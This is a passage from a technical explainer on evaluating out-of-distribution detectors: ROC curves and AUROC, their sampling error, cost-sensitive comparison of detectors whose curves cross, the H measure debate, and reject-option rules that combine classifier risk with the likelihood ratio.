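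The curve also doesn't depend on the OOD prior π, because each rate is a share within one group. The share of OOD inputs in a benchmark usually just reflects the sizes of the datasets. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested CIFAR-10 against photographs of scenes, about two thirds of the test inputs were OOD, which would be unusual for a deployed system. Their AUROC of 95% would be the same on average if only one input in a hundred were OOD. The area under the precision–recall curve would change, because precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and that depends on π. For a random detector, the area is roughly π, so it would fall from 67% to 1%.

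The ROC curve depends on the kind of outliers, though not on their number. At a given threshold, the TPR on a mixture of house numbers and scenes is the average of the two separate TPRs, weighted by each kind's share of the mixture, and the same holds for the AUROC. Averaging the AUROC over six datasets therefore gives the AUROC for outliers drawn equally often from each. If most outliers in deployment are of one kind, the relevant average gives that kind more weight.

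Finally, the curve shows every threshold at once, so a badly chosen threshold cannot make a good score look bad. Wixted illustrates the problem with two people who try to recognise faces they have seen before. One is right about 84% of both the old and the new faces. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also calls half of the new ones old, for an average accuracy of 74%. The operating points (0.16, 0.84) and (0.50, 0.98) both lie on the curve of the normal example. Under that model, the two people can tell old faces from new ones equally well, and their accuracies differ only because the second is more willing to answer "old".

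Hanley and McNeil defend the area because they consider it important to separate how well an imaging method discriminates from questions about costs and the mix of patients. A hospital that buys a scanner still has to answer those questions, and anyone who deploys an OOD detector has to answer the equivalent ones.

### How precisely a test set fixes the curve

A measured ROC curve is a staircase. With n_in ID inputs, n_out OOD inputs and no ties, each step to the right is 1/n_in wide and each step up is 1/n_out high. The left end of the curve, where the FPR is low enough for many practical uses, therefore depends on very few ID inputs.

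With 10,000 ID test inputs, the point at an FPR of 0.001 depends on the ten that score highest. A threshold with a true FPR of 0.001 will flag between 4 and 16 ID inputs in about 96% of test sets, so the measured FPR could easily be 0.0004 or 0.0016. Because the curve is steep here, small errors in the FPR correspond to large differences in the TPR. In the normal example, the slope at this point is about 65, and the TPR is 0.09 at an FPR of 0.0004 and 0.17 at an FPR of 0.0016. Two research groups could therefore report quite different TPRs for the same detector at a measured FPR of 0.001. Halving the error would take four times as many ID inputs.

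Hajek and Kang bound the error of the whole curve when the scores are likelihood ratios. The probability that the measured curve strays from the true one by δ or more is at most

2·exp(−2·n_in·δ²) + 2·exp(−2·n_out·δ²).

Here "within δ" means that the measured curve lies between two copies of the true one, one shifted left and up by δ and the other right and down by δ. With 10,000 inputs of each kind, the measured curve is within about 0.015 of the true one with 95% probability. That is precise enough for the middle of the curve but useless at an FPR of 0.001, which is fifteen times smaller than the error. With only 1,000 OOD inputs, δ grows to about 0.043, however many ID inputs there are.

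The area is easier to estimate because it uses every pair. The pairs are not independent, however, since each input appears in many of them. Hanley and McNeil give a standard error that accounts for this. Writing A for the area,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n_out − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (n_in − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / (n_in·n_out).

Q1 is the probability that two random OOD inputs both score above one random ID input, and Q2 is the probability that one random OOD input scores above two random ID inputs. One can estimate both from the test scores or use Hanley and McNeil's approximations, Q1 = A/(2 − A) and Q2 = 2A²/(1 + A). The usual 95% confidence interval is A ± 1.96·SE.

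Their own data came from one reader who rated 109 brain scans, 51 of them abnormal, on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. A smooth curve fitted to the ratings had an area of 0.905 with a standard error of 0.031, giving an interval of 0.845 to 0.965. OOD benchmarks are much larger. In the normal example, Q1 and Q2 are both about 0.866, so with 10,000 inputs of each kind the interval is only 0.004 either side of 0.92. With only 100 OOD inputs, the interval widens to about 0.026 either side, and collecting more ID inputs would barely narrow it.

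A symmetric interval is less reliable when the area is close to 1, as it often is for easy outliers, because the estimates are then skewed towards 0.5. Hanley and McNeil recommend using an exact, asymmetric interval instead. Their formula also treats one detector at a time. They calculate that an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between areas of 0.825 and 0.90 requires separate sets of 176 normal and 176 abnormal cases for each detector. When two detectors score the same inputs, as they do in OOD benchmarks, a paired comparison is much more sensitive because the same hard cases affect both.

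These intervals describe how much the area would vary with new samples from the same two distributions. They don't account for the choice of outliers. In the earlier proxy experiment, one detector was nearly perfect on house numbers and worse than guessing on scenes, and an interval computed from house numbers alone would have given no sign of the failure on scenes.

### When one curve lies above another

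If detector A's curve lies on or above detector B's at every FPR, for the same p_in and p_out, then A dominates B. This means that for every OOD prior and every pair of fixed losses for the two types of error, A's best operating point has an expected loss no higher than B's.

This follows from the average loss per input, (1 − π)·a·FPR + π·b·(1 − TPR), where a and b are the losses from a false alarm and a miss. At the FPR where B's average loss is lowest, A has an operating point with at least the same TPR, possibly with randomisation. The first term is then the same for both detectors and the second is no larger for A, whatever the values of π, a and b, so A's average loss is no higher than B's. The same comparison shows that A is at least as good under any limit on the FPR. Provost and Fawcett extend the principle to every performance measure that never gets worse when the TPR rises or the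 FPR falls.

In the normal example, the likelihood ratio dominates the two-sided detector, so a team can choose between them without knowing how harmful each type of error is or how common outliers will be. It needs that information later to set the likelihood ratio's threshold. It can't reuse the two-sided detector's threshold because the two scores are on different scales.

The word "fixed" in the definition means that every false alarm is as bad as any other, and likewise for misses. A curve shows how many outliers a detector catches but not which ones, so a dominant detector can still be the worse choice if the few it misses are the dangerous ones. Dominance may also not hold for a p_out other than the one used in the comparison.

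If one detector dominates another, its area is at least as large. But a detector with a larger area may not dominate, because the two curves can cross. Which detector is better then depends on the costs and the prior.

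## Comparing detectors when errors have costs

Detectors A and B have ROC curves that cross. Their scores on ID inputs both follow N(0,1). Detector A is the normal example used so far, with OOD scores from N(2,1). Detector B's OOD scores follow N(3, 3²), so they are higher on average but much more spread out. A's AUROC is 0.92 and B's is Φ(3/√10), or 0.83. On most benchmarks, that gap would be enough to rank A above B.

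A threshold t gives both detectors the same FPR, because their ID scores have the same distribution. A's TPR is Φ(2 − t) and B's is Φ(1 − t/3). These are equal at t = 1.5, so the ROC curves cross at an FPR of 0.067 and a TPR of 0.69. B catches more outliers at lower FPRs, and A catches more at higher ones. At an FPR of 0.01, for example, B catches 59% of outliers and A catches 37%.

### Equal-cost lines

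Write c_fa and c_miss for the costs of one false alarm and one miss, which earlier sections called a and b. The expected cost per input is then

(1 − π)·c_fa·FPR + π·c_miss·(1 − TPR).

Suppose we raise the FPR by a small amount d. This adds (1 − π)·c_fa·d to the cost. To cancel it, the TPR has to rise by m·d, where

m = (1 − π)·c_fa / (π·c_miss).

All operating points with the same cost therefore lie on a straight line of slope m, and the lines for different costs are parallel. Lines nearer the top left corner have lower costs, so the best operating point is where the line nearest that corner that still meets the ROC curve touches it. If the curve is smooth at that point, its slope there is also m. For a likelihood-ratio score, this point gives the same threshold as the Bayesian form of the problem.

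The prior and the costs affect the choice only through m. If one input in a thousand is OOD and a miss costs as much as 100 false alarms, m is 9.99. It is also 9.99 if 9.1% of inputs are OOD and the two errors cost the same, so a given detector has the same best operating point in both cases.

Powers (2015), in *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation*, notes that if the curve has a sharp elbow at the best point, the costs must change a lot before another point becomes better. On a smooth curve like A's, every change in m moves the best point a little.

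### A reversal

The table gives the best operating point of each detector for two users, with the cost of a false alarm set to 1.

| User | Detector | Threshold | FPR | TPR | Cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π = 0.001, a miss costs 100 | A | 2.15 | 0.016 | 0.44 | 0.072 |
| π = 0.001, a miss costs 100 | B | 2.61 | 0.005 | 0.55 | 0.049 |
| π = 0.5, a miss costs 1 | A | 1.00 | 0.159 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
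| π = 0.5, a miss costs 1 | B | 1.56 | 0.060 | 0.68 | 0.19 |

For the first user, A's cost is 0.999 × 0.0157 + 0.1 × 0.560 = 0.072, and B's is 0.999 × 0.0045 + 0.1 × 0.448 = 0.049. Never flagging anything would have a cost of 0.1. In a million inputs, A raises about 15,700 false alarms and misses 560 of the 1,000 outliers, while B raises about 4,500 and misses 448. B makes fewer errors of both kinds, despite its lower AUROC. For the second user, A has the lower cost.

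B has the lower expected cost when m is above 1.69, the slope of the one line that is tangent to both curves, and A does when m is below it. If both errors cost the same, B is the better choice whenever outliers make up less than 37% of inputs. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, B is better only when outliers make up less than about 0.6%. A team that knows only that π, the fraction of outliers, is between 0.05% and 0.5% can still choose B.

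### False alarms when outliers are rare

Detector A has a TPR of 0.64 at an FPR of 0.05. On a million inputs with π = 0.001, it raises 640 true alarms and 49,950 false ones. Only about 1.3% of its alarms are therefore true, compared with 93% at π = 0.5.

Such a detector costs less than never flagging if its TPR/FPR, here 12.8, is greater than m. If a miss costs as much as 100 false alarms, m is 9.99 and the detector lowers the total cost, even though 79 of every 80 alarms are false. If a miss costs only as much as 10 false alarms, m is 99.9 and using the detector costs over five times as much as never flagging.

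Ratios of this size occur in credit-card fraud. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) describes this case, with roughly 1,000 legitimate transactions for each fraudulent one. A false alarm costs little more than a phone call by the bank's staff, while a missed fraud can cost thousands of dollars.

### The FPR at 95% TPR

The other common benchmark metric, the FPR at 95% TPR, measures one point on the ROC curve instead of the area under it. For detector B, its value changes completely depending on which class is treated as positive.

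With OOD as the positive class, A flags 36% of ID inputs when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. B has to lower its threshold to −1.93 to catch as many, and it then flags 97% of ID inputs, which is worse than the 95% expected from random flagging. This happens because B's OOD scores are so spread out that the lowest ones fall below nearly all ID scores.

With ID as the positive class, the figure is the miss rate of a detector that flags 5% of ID inputs, which is 36% for A and 33% for B. This puts B slightly ahead, whereas the other convention puts A far ahead. A's figure is the same under both conventions because its ID and OOD scores have distributions of the same shape. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues warn that reporting results under only one convention can mislead.

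Both versions also imply a ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm. For detector A at π = 0.001, catching 95% of outliers is the best policy only if a miss costs about as much as 3,600 false alarms. Flagging 5% of ID inputs is best if a miss costs about as much as 275. For the first user in the table, whose misses cost 100, running A at 95% TPR would cost 0.37 per input, more than three times the cost with no detector.

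In published results, AUROC and FPR at 95% TPR also rank real detectors differently. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested about 20 methods with ImageNet as ID and averaged results over five OOD datasets. RMDS, a variant of the Mahalanobis distance, had an AUROC of 91.0% and an FPR of 46.3%. SCALE, which rescales the network's activations, had a lower AUROC of 87.0% but a better FPR of 35.0%. Two other methods both had AUROCs of 86.9%, but their FPRs were 44.6% and 74.3%.

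Lee and colleagues' own score is higher for ID inputs, which suggests that they count ID as positive. If so, RMDS misses 46% of outliers when it flags 5% of ID inputs, and SCALE misses 35%. Since RMDS has the larger area under its curve, it must then detect more outliers than SCALE at higher FPRs, so the two curves cross.

In their main tests, Lee and colleagues used equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs in every batch. Some of the methods, including their own, learn from the inputs they receive, so their ROC curves can depend on π. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that very unbalanced batches can destabilise their method, but report that it still works with 1% outliers after a suitable start.

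### Hand's objection to the AUROC

It was already well known that the AUROC can be misleading when ROC curves cross. Hand (2009) raised a deeper objection in *Measuring classifier performance*, arguing that the AUROC is an average cost, but that the costs being averaged differ from one detector to the next.

Let c = c_fa/(c_fa + c_miss), where c_fa and c_miss are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. Then c is 0.5 if the two errors cost the same and about 0.01 if a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. If c is known, the best threshold is the score at which the posterior probability of being OOD equals c. If c is unknown, a natural approach is to choose a distribution for it, find the lowest possible cost at each c, and average those costs over the distribution.

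One such distribution leads to the AUROC. Pick a random input from the stream, use its score T as the threshold, and take the value of c for which T would be the best threshold. In symbols, with f_in and f_out as the densities of ID and OOD scores, T has density

f(T) = (1 − π)·f_in(T) + π·f_out(T),

and the matching cost share is c(T) = π·f_out(T)/f(T). With costs scaled to sum to 1, the cost at T is (1 − π)·c·FPR + π·(1 − c)·(1 − TPR). Multiplying it by f(T) gives

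π(1 − π)·[f_out(T)·FPR(T) + f_in(T)·(1 − TPR(T))].

Now integrate over T. Each term in the bracket becomes the probability that a random ID input outscores a random OOD input, which is 1 − AUROC. The average lowest cost is therefore

2π(1 − π)·(1 − AUROC).

A higher AUROC thus means a lower average cost, but c(T) and f(T) both come from the detector's own scores. Even when two detectors do the same job, comparing them by AUROC therefore applies different assumptions about how bad a miss is to each one. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone.

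The effect is large for A and B at π = 0.001. In A's average, the median cost ratio makes a miss as costly as about 7,400 false alarms. In B's, the median is about 3,400, after replacing B's non-concave ROC curve with its convex hull, as Hand's argument requires. Ratios of 100 or less get 1.6% of the weight for A and 0.5% for B. These percentages are the shares of inputs that each detector would flag at the first user's best threshold. The AUROC therefore gives almost no weight to the cost ratios of this user or of anyone for whom misses are less costly relative to false alarms.

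Hand also constructed two ROC curves with the same area of 0.75. Equal costs get about 70% of the weight in the average for one curve and none in the average for the other. On a small set of real bank data, two classifiers had AUROCs of 0.567 and 0.591, but Hand's alternative, the H measure, reversed their order with values of 0.038 and 0.035. Both classifiers were barely better than chance and the differences are tiny, so the example shows that a reversal can happen, but not that it often matters.

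### The reply

In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) accept Hand's algebra but reject its underlying assumption that users always choose the best threshold for their costs, which they call overly optimistic. Users may not know how to find that threshold, and the best one on validation data may not be the best on new data.

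They drop the link between threshold and costs. The threshold is still the score of a randomly chosen input, but the costs come from a separate, uniform distribution that is the same for every detector. To combine costs with the prior, they use what they call the skew,

z = π·c_miss / (π·c_miss + (1 − π)·c_fa),

which equals 1/(1 + m). The normalised cost at a threshold is z·(1 − TPR) + (1 − z)·FPR. If z is uniform between 0 and 1, and the threshold is equally likely to come from an ID or an OOD input, the expected cost is

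1/4 + (1 − AUROC)/2.

This is 0.29 for A and 0.34 for B. The cost distribution no longer depends on the detector, so Hand's charge of incoherence fails under this reading. *Technical Note: Towards ROC Curves in Cost Space* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) gets another linear link to the AUROC by setting the share of inputs flagged equal to the skew or the cost share.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos responded in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure…?* (2013). They agree that the AUROC is coherent if an outside constraint fixes the share of inputs to flag, as when a clinic can examine only so many people. But the AUROC then treats every share, from hardly anyone to almost everyone, as equally likely, which they think is seldom if ever appropriate. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) restates Hand's diagnosis in the same terms, saying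 that the AUROC gives equal weight to every share acted on.

Hand's word "incoherent" is too strong for AUROC, since his objection applies only to users who set the best threshold for costs they know. But the interpretation that defends AUROC describes an odd user, who learns the costs and then ignores them when picking a threshold. Under this interpretation, even a perfect detector has an expected cost of 1/4, entirely because of badly chosen thresholds. A team that deploys an OOD detector usually has some idea of the costs or a limit on false alarms, and sets the threshold accordingly. For such a team, a difference in AUROC is not a difference in expected cost, and when the ROC curves cross, the detector with the higher AUROC can have the higher expected cost.

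Both sides agree that the AUROC is a ranking probability, which involves no costs. It also ranks two detectors reliably if one's ROC curve dominates the other's.

### Averaging over a range of false-positive rates

A partial area under the ROC curve covers only a chosen range of FPRs, so the user has to specify that range but neither costs nor a prior. *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it to score a cosmology contest. Entrants have to detect simulated maps of matter in the universe that rest on different physical assumptions from the training maps, without seeing any examples of such maps beforehand. The score is the average TPR at 100 FPRs between 0.001 and 0.05, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so 59 of them are below 0.01.

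Dai and colleagues chose this range because it runs from weak evidence to roughly the three-sigma standard used in science. By this measure, A scores 0.35 and B scores 0.58, which reverses their AUROC ranking.

Hand's objection still applies to users who think in terms of costs. At an FPR of 0.05, the slope is 3.63 on A's curve and 1.16 on B's, so this FPR is optimal at different costs for the two detectors. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) also distinguishes weighting FPRs, as partial areas do, from weighting costs, as Hand proposes. Hand prefers costs because they belong to the problem, whereas the user chooses the FPR. This argument is less convincing when the limit on false alarms is part of the problem, as in the Neyman–Pearson form. A laboratory with a fixed significance level, or a team with fixed time for checking alarms, has good reason to average over FPRs.

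### Cost curves and the H measure

Drummond and Holte introduced the cost curve, which lets a user compare detectors before choosing the costs. It plots the lowest normalised cost a detector can achieve against the skew z. Each threshold gives a straight line from the FPR at z = 0 to the miss rate at z = 1, and the cost curve is the lower edge of all these lines. The curves for A and B cross at z = 0.37. B has the lower cost for the first user in the earlier table, at z = 0.09, and A has the lower cost for the second, at z = 0.5. Someone who knows only a range for z can check whether the curves cross within it.

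The curve uses the best threshold at every z, so it is a lower limit on users' expected costs. The first user's expected cost is 0.072 with A's best threshold but 0.086 with the conventional 5% FPR. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) recommend choosing the threshold by a method that suits the available information, then comparing expected costs under that method.

The H measure reduces such a comparison to one number. It averages each detector's lowest cost over the same distribution of c, then rescales the average so that 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Hand's default distribution, Beta(2,2), has density 6c(1 − c), which is highest at equal costs and falls to zero at the extremes. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) counts H among the few measures that rank classifiers in line with total cost.

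H depends on π as well as on c. Hand considers this necessary for any measure of cost, while Flach and colleagues point out that one can average over the skew instead. The dependence is a problem for OOD detection because the share of OOD inputs in a benchmark is arbitrary, and a researcher who calculates H from that share is using it as the prior, perhaps without noticing.

The table compares these measures for A and B.

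| Measure | What the user specifies | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | nothing | 0.92 | 0.83 | A |
| FPR at 95% TPR, OOD positive | a miss rate of 5% | 0.36 | 0.97 | A |
| Miss rate at 5% FPR | an FPR of 5% | 0.36 | 0.33 | B |
| Average TPR, log-spaced FPRs | FPR from 0.001 to 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.58 | B |
| Area under the cost curve | every skew equally likely | 0.11 | 0.14 | A |
| H with Beta(2,2) | π = 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.48 | A |
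| H with Beta(2,2) | π = 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.35 | B |

The last two rows differ only in π. In the last row, the default distribution centres on equal costs, where flagging is rarely worthwhile because outliers are so uncommon, so A's best policy is to flag almost nothing. B's value depends on FPRs of around 0.0001 or less, where a test set of 10,000 ID inputs would contain about one false alarm. That value is exact for these theoretical distributions, but nobody could measure it reliably on an ordinary benchmark.

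Hand and Anagnostopoulos proposed Beta(π + 1, 2 − π), which peaks at c = π, after researchers with rare classes told them that a symmetric default did not suit their work. At π = 0.001, the peak is where a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. But the distribution is so wide that half of its weight falls where a miss is less than about 2.4 times as bad. Their formula has a parameter k that narrows the distribution. Its default is 3, but it would have to be around 1,000 or more to concentrate the weight near the peak. A user who has a cost ratio in mind should state it and not rely on the default.

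### Averaging over thresholds

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues address a different problem, which is that nobody can set the threshold perfectly. Two detectors can both have an AUROC of 100% even if one has a wide gap between its ID and OOD scores and the other has almost none. A small mistake in the threshold would harm only the second. The metric they propose, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), requires scores between 0 and 1. It averages the FPR and the miss rate over all thresholds in that range, so lower is better.

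The average FPR over all thresholds is just the mean ID score, and the average miss rate is one minus the mean OOD score. So

AUTC = (1 + mean ID score − mean OOD score)/2.

Flach and colleagues' expected cost also reduces to the AUTC if the skew and the threshold are both uniform. Someone using the AUTC specifies no costs but assumes that the scale of the scores is meaningful. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling the scores changes the AUTC, although it need not change any decision. They also note that the AUTC weights both types of error equally, and suggest reporting its two parts separately or weighting them by severity.

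Their own results show that a detector with a better AUTC can perform much worse at a fixed FPR. They compared ODIN with SNGP, a network whose last layer approximates a Gaussian process, using CIFAR-10 as ID. With Tiny ImageNet as the outliers, SNGP had the better AUTC, at 26.4% against 33.6%. But when each detector flagged 5% of ID photographs, SNGP missed 14.1% of the outliers and ODIN missed 4.3%. A developer who sets the threshold from ID data would prefer ODIN for those outliers.

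Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend reporting, alongside the AUTC, both error rates at a single threshold chosen using ID data or a separate set of outliers. These error rates are more useful than the area because they describe the errors that a deployed system would make.

### Stating costs and a range of priors

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, propose an evaluation for medical classifiers that requires more information. The user specifies the relative cost of the two errors and lower and upper limits for how common the condition will be. The evaluation averages cost-weighted performance over that range. Flores and colleagues find these limits easier to think about than the parameters of a beta distribution.

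They also require the scores to be usable as probabilities, since the AUROC measures only how a score would perform if it were ideally calibrated. If the prior changes from π₀ in the test data to π in use, Bayes' theorem gives the corrected odds:

new odds = old odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)].

Suppose a detector gives an input a 90% probability of being OOD on a benchmark where half of the inputs are OOD. The odds are 9 to 1. If the proportion of OOD inputs in use is π = 0.001, the odds fall to about 0.009, a probability of 0.9%. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the system should flag an input only when its probability of being OOD is above 1/101, or 0.99%, so it should let this one pass. A detector that kept the benchmark's probabilities would flag far too many inputs.

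The scores need to be accurate only where the threshold might fall. If π is between 0.0005 and 0.005 and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold on the likelihood ratio is between about 2 and 20. Errors of scale outside that range do not affect decisions unless they move an input across the threshold.

The correction assumes label shift, meaning the classes become more or less common but each keeps the same distribution of inputs. Flores and colleagues argue that this holds in many clinical settings, where a disease produces the same signs wherever it occurs. The assumption is stronger for OOD detection, because p_out covers everything outside the training distribution. If a camera starts to record snow as well as unfamiliar animals, π rises and p_out changes too. The developer can correct the odds for the new π, but the TPR from the benchmark may no longer apply.

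## When the detector decides whether a classifier answers

When the detector decides whether a classifier answers, false alarms are no longer all equally bad. Flagging an ID photograph loses a good answer if the classifier would have labelled it correctly, but prevents a mistake otherwise. The best rule therefore depends on how reliable the classifier is on each input, as well as on the likelihood ratio.

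### The rule and its derivation

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, assign a loss to each outcome. Rejecting an input means flagging it and withholding the classifier's answer.

| | The classifier answers | The system rejects |
|---|---|---|
| ID input | r(x) on average | ε1 |
| OOD input | ε2 | ε3 |

The conditional risk r(x) is the expected loss of the classifier's answer on x if x is ID. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, r(x) is the probability that the classifier mislabels x. The derivation assumes ε2 is larger than ε3, which makes rejecting an OOD input better than answering it.

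An input x is ID with weight (1 − π)·p_in(x) and OOD with weight π·p_out(x). The expected losses of the two decisions are therefore proportional to

answer: (1 − π)·p_in(x)·r(x) + π·p_out(x)·ε2

reject: (1 − π)·p_in(x)·ε1 + π·p_out(x)·ε3.

The system should reject x if answering has the larger expected loss. Moving the OOD terms to one side and dividing by (1 − π)·p_in(x) gives the rule: reject x if

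r(x) + (ε2 − ε3)·π/(1 − π)·g(x) > ε1,

where g(x) = p_out(x)/p_in(x) is the likelihood ratio. If the two sides are equal, either decision is optimal.

Even when outliers are possible, the classifier should give the label with the lowest expected loss on ID data, because every answer to an OOD input incurs the same loss, ε2.

Solving the inequality for g(x) shows how the rule differs from the Bayesian form of the Neyman–Pearson problem:

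g(x) > (ε1 − r(x))·(1 − π) / ((ε2 − ε3)·π).

This is the earlier threshold (1 − π)·a/(π·b), except that the loss from a false alarm, a, is now ε1 − r(x), because rejecting an ID input incurs a loss of ε1 but avoids the loss from the classifier's answer. The less reliable the classifier is on x, the less evidence the system needs that x is an outlier before rejecting it.

### Three inputs

Suppose that 5% of inputs are OOD, and that the loss is 0.2 for rejecting an ID input, 1 for answering an OOD input and 0 for rejecting an OOD input. The factor in front of g(x) is then 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. The table shows the rule applied to three photographs.

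| Photograph | r(x) | g(x) | r(x) + 0.053·g(x) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.305 | reject |
| Unfamiliar | 0.01 | 5 | 0.273 | reject |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 2 | 0.155 | accept |

The ambiguous photograph is almost certainly ID, but the classifier has a 30% chance of mislabeling it. The classifier would almost certainly label the unfamiliar photograph correctly if it were ID, but there is a 21% chance that it is OOD.

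A threshold on g alone cannot make these three decisions, because it would have to reject the ambiguous photograph, with a ratio of 0.1, and accept the ordinary one, with a ratio of 2. A threshold on r alone fails too, because it would have to reject an input with a risk of 0.01 and accept one with a risk of 0.05.

### The normal example with a classifier

The same thing happens in the normal example, with p_in = N(0,1) and p_out = N(2,1). Suppose again that x is a noisy measurement and the classifier decides whether the underlying quantity is positive. If the quantity and the noise are both normal and noise makes up a fifth of the variance of x, the classifier's risk is r(x) = Φ(−2|x|), which is 50% at x = 0, 16% at ±0.5 and 2% at ±1. Over all ID inputs, the classifier is wrong 14.8% of the time.

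The table compares three rules, using the same losses and OOD prior as for the photographs. Each rule uses the best threshold for its score.

| Score | Rejects x | FPR | TPR | Selective risk | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g(x) | above −0.43 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.052 | 0.143 |
| r(x) | between −0.44 and 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.143 |
| r(x) + 0.053·g(x) | between −0.43 and 0.45, or above 1.67 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.054 | 0.121 |

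The selective risk is the average loss on the ID inputs that the system accepts. Always answering and always rejecting both have an expected loss of about 0.19.

The combined rule rejects two separate regions, one where the classifier is unreliable and one where outliers are likely. A threshold on g can reject the values near zero only if it also rejects everything above them, including the many ID values around 1 that the classifier classifies well. If a team ignored the classifier's mistakes and flagged only values above 1.67, its expected loss would be 0.168.

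The likelihood ratio has an AUROC of 0.92 here, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no score can have a higher one. However, r(x) + 0.053·g(x) is a better score for deciding when the classifier should answer.

### Limits instead of losses

Losses can be hard to compare when they are in different units. If a classifier estimates a patient's age, its errors are measured in years, while a rejection takes up a doctor's time. Users can avoid the comparison by setting limits on the error rates.

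Without OOD inputs, π is zero and the rule reduces to the one C. K. Chow published in 1970, which rejects x when r(x) is above ε1. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, show that a threshold on r(x) also solves two other versions of this problem. In the first, the user fixes the share of inputs to answer and minimises the selective risk, and in the second, the user limits the selective risk and answers as many inputs as possible. The threshold in the second version is usually higher than the limit, because the limit applies to the average risk of the accepted inputs. For example, the rule based on r(x) in the table above has a selective risk of 5% but accepts individual inputs with a risk of up to 19%.

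With OOD inputs, Franc and colleagues minimise the selective risk subject to limits on both error rates. Let the FPR be at most α and the TPR at least β. The best rule is again a threshold on a weighted sum: reject x if

r(x) + μ·g(x) > λ.

To see why, we can assume the FPR is exactly α, because a system with a lower FPR could reject some accepted inputs at random without changing its selective risk or lowering its TPR. The number of accepted ID inputs is then fixed, so the selective risk depends only on their total risk. To this total we add a penalty μ for each accepted OOD input and subtract a reward λ for each accepted ID input. Accepting x adds p_in(x)·(r(x) + μ·g(x) − λ), so the system should accept x when this is negative. We choose μ and λ so that the rule meets the limits.

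If the TPR limit is easy to meet, μ is zero and the best score is r(x) alone. A stricter limit requires a larger μ. At the extreme, only the likelihood-ratio test can meet both limits, so the system cannot change which inputs it accepts to avoid the classifier's mistakes.

Franc and colleagues tested this on artificial data with three overlapping ID classes on a line and normally distributed outliers. They knew every distribution exactly. They treat ID as positive, so their minimum TPR of 0.7 and maximum FPR of 0.2 become a maximum FPR of 0.3 and a minimum TPR of 0.8 when OOD is treated as positive.

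| Score | AUROC | Selective risk within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| g(x) | 0.88 | 0.157 |
| r(x) + 0.2·g(x) | 0.86 | 0.143 |
| r(x) | 0.76 | cannot meet both limits |
| r(x) + μ·g(x), with μ chosen to suit the limits | 0.88 | 0.133 |

Among the scores that meet the limits, the likelihood ratio has both the highest AUROC and the highest selective risk. It catches more than the required 80% of outliers. The two-score rule instead uses some of its allowed false alarms to reject ID inputs that the classifier would probably get wrong.

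The two figures in the last row describe different settings of μ. Franc and colleagues draw the ROC curve of the two-score rule by choosing, at each TPR, the μ that gives the lowest FPR. When the distributions are known, this curve is the same as the likelihood ratio's. The μ that achieves a selective risk of 0.133 separates ID from OOD inputs somewhat less well but produces fewer wrong answers.

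Instead of setting a minimum TPR, a user who knows π can limit the share of accepted inputs that are OOD. With π = 0.25 in the artificial data, Franc and colleagues required that at least 90% of accepted inputs be ID. At an FPR of 0.3, this requirement allows the system to accept 23% of OOD inputs instead of 20%, and the selective risk of the two-score rule falls to 0.129.

### When the ROC curve is the right comparison

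If mistakes on ID inputs carry no penalty, r(x) is zero everywhere and the best rule is a threshold on g alone. The same is true if the classifier is equally unreliable on every ID input, because a constant r(x) only shifts the threshold. All false alarms are then equally bad, and the earlier results about ROC curves apply in full. One example is a network intrusion detector that is not paired with a classifier.

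The ROC curve is also useful when the classifier's mistakes do matter, because it shows which limits on the error rates can be met. In the artificial data, the score r(x) has to flag at least 42% of ID inputs to catch 80% of outliers, so no threshold on it can catch that many with an FPR of 30% or less. If a pair of limits lies above the likelihood ratio's ROC curve, no rule can satisfy both, however it treats the classifier's mistakes. Measuring either curve requires a sample of OOD inputs.

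### The same area but different mistakes

Franc and colleagues also compared existing detectors on real images. One was ViM, which combines the classifier's outputs with a measure of how far an input's features differ from the main patterns in the training features. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, ViM and the softmax baseline performed almost equally by AUROC, scoring 0.872 and 0.871.

When both detectors had to accept at least 80% of ID photographs and reject at least 79% of outliers, ViM's selective risk was 0.0123 and the baseline's was 0.0068. The system would mislabel about 123 of every 10,000 accepted ID photographs with ViM and about 68 with the baseline.

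The difference can be much larger. With handwritten digits as ID and letters as OOD, ReAct, which caps unusually large activations inside the network, had a higher AUROC than the baseline (0.962 versus 0.936). But its selective risk was 0.0064, about 45 times the baseline's 0.00014. Mistakes on handwritten digits are so rare that the baseline's risk represents only one or two images.

Combining two scores helped less on real images than in theory. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the best single detector was a nearest-neighbour score, with an AUROC of 0.896 and a selective risk of 0.00665. Adding the softmax score left the AUROC unchanged and reduced the selective risk to 0.00652, a difference of about one image in 8,000.

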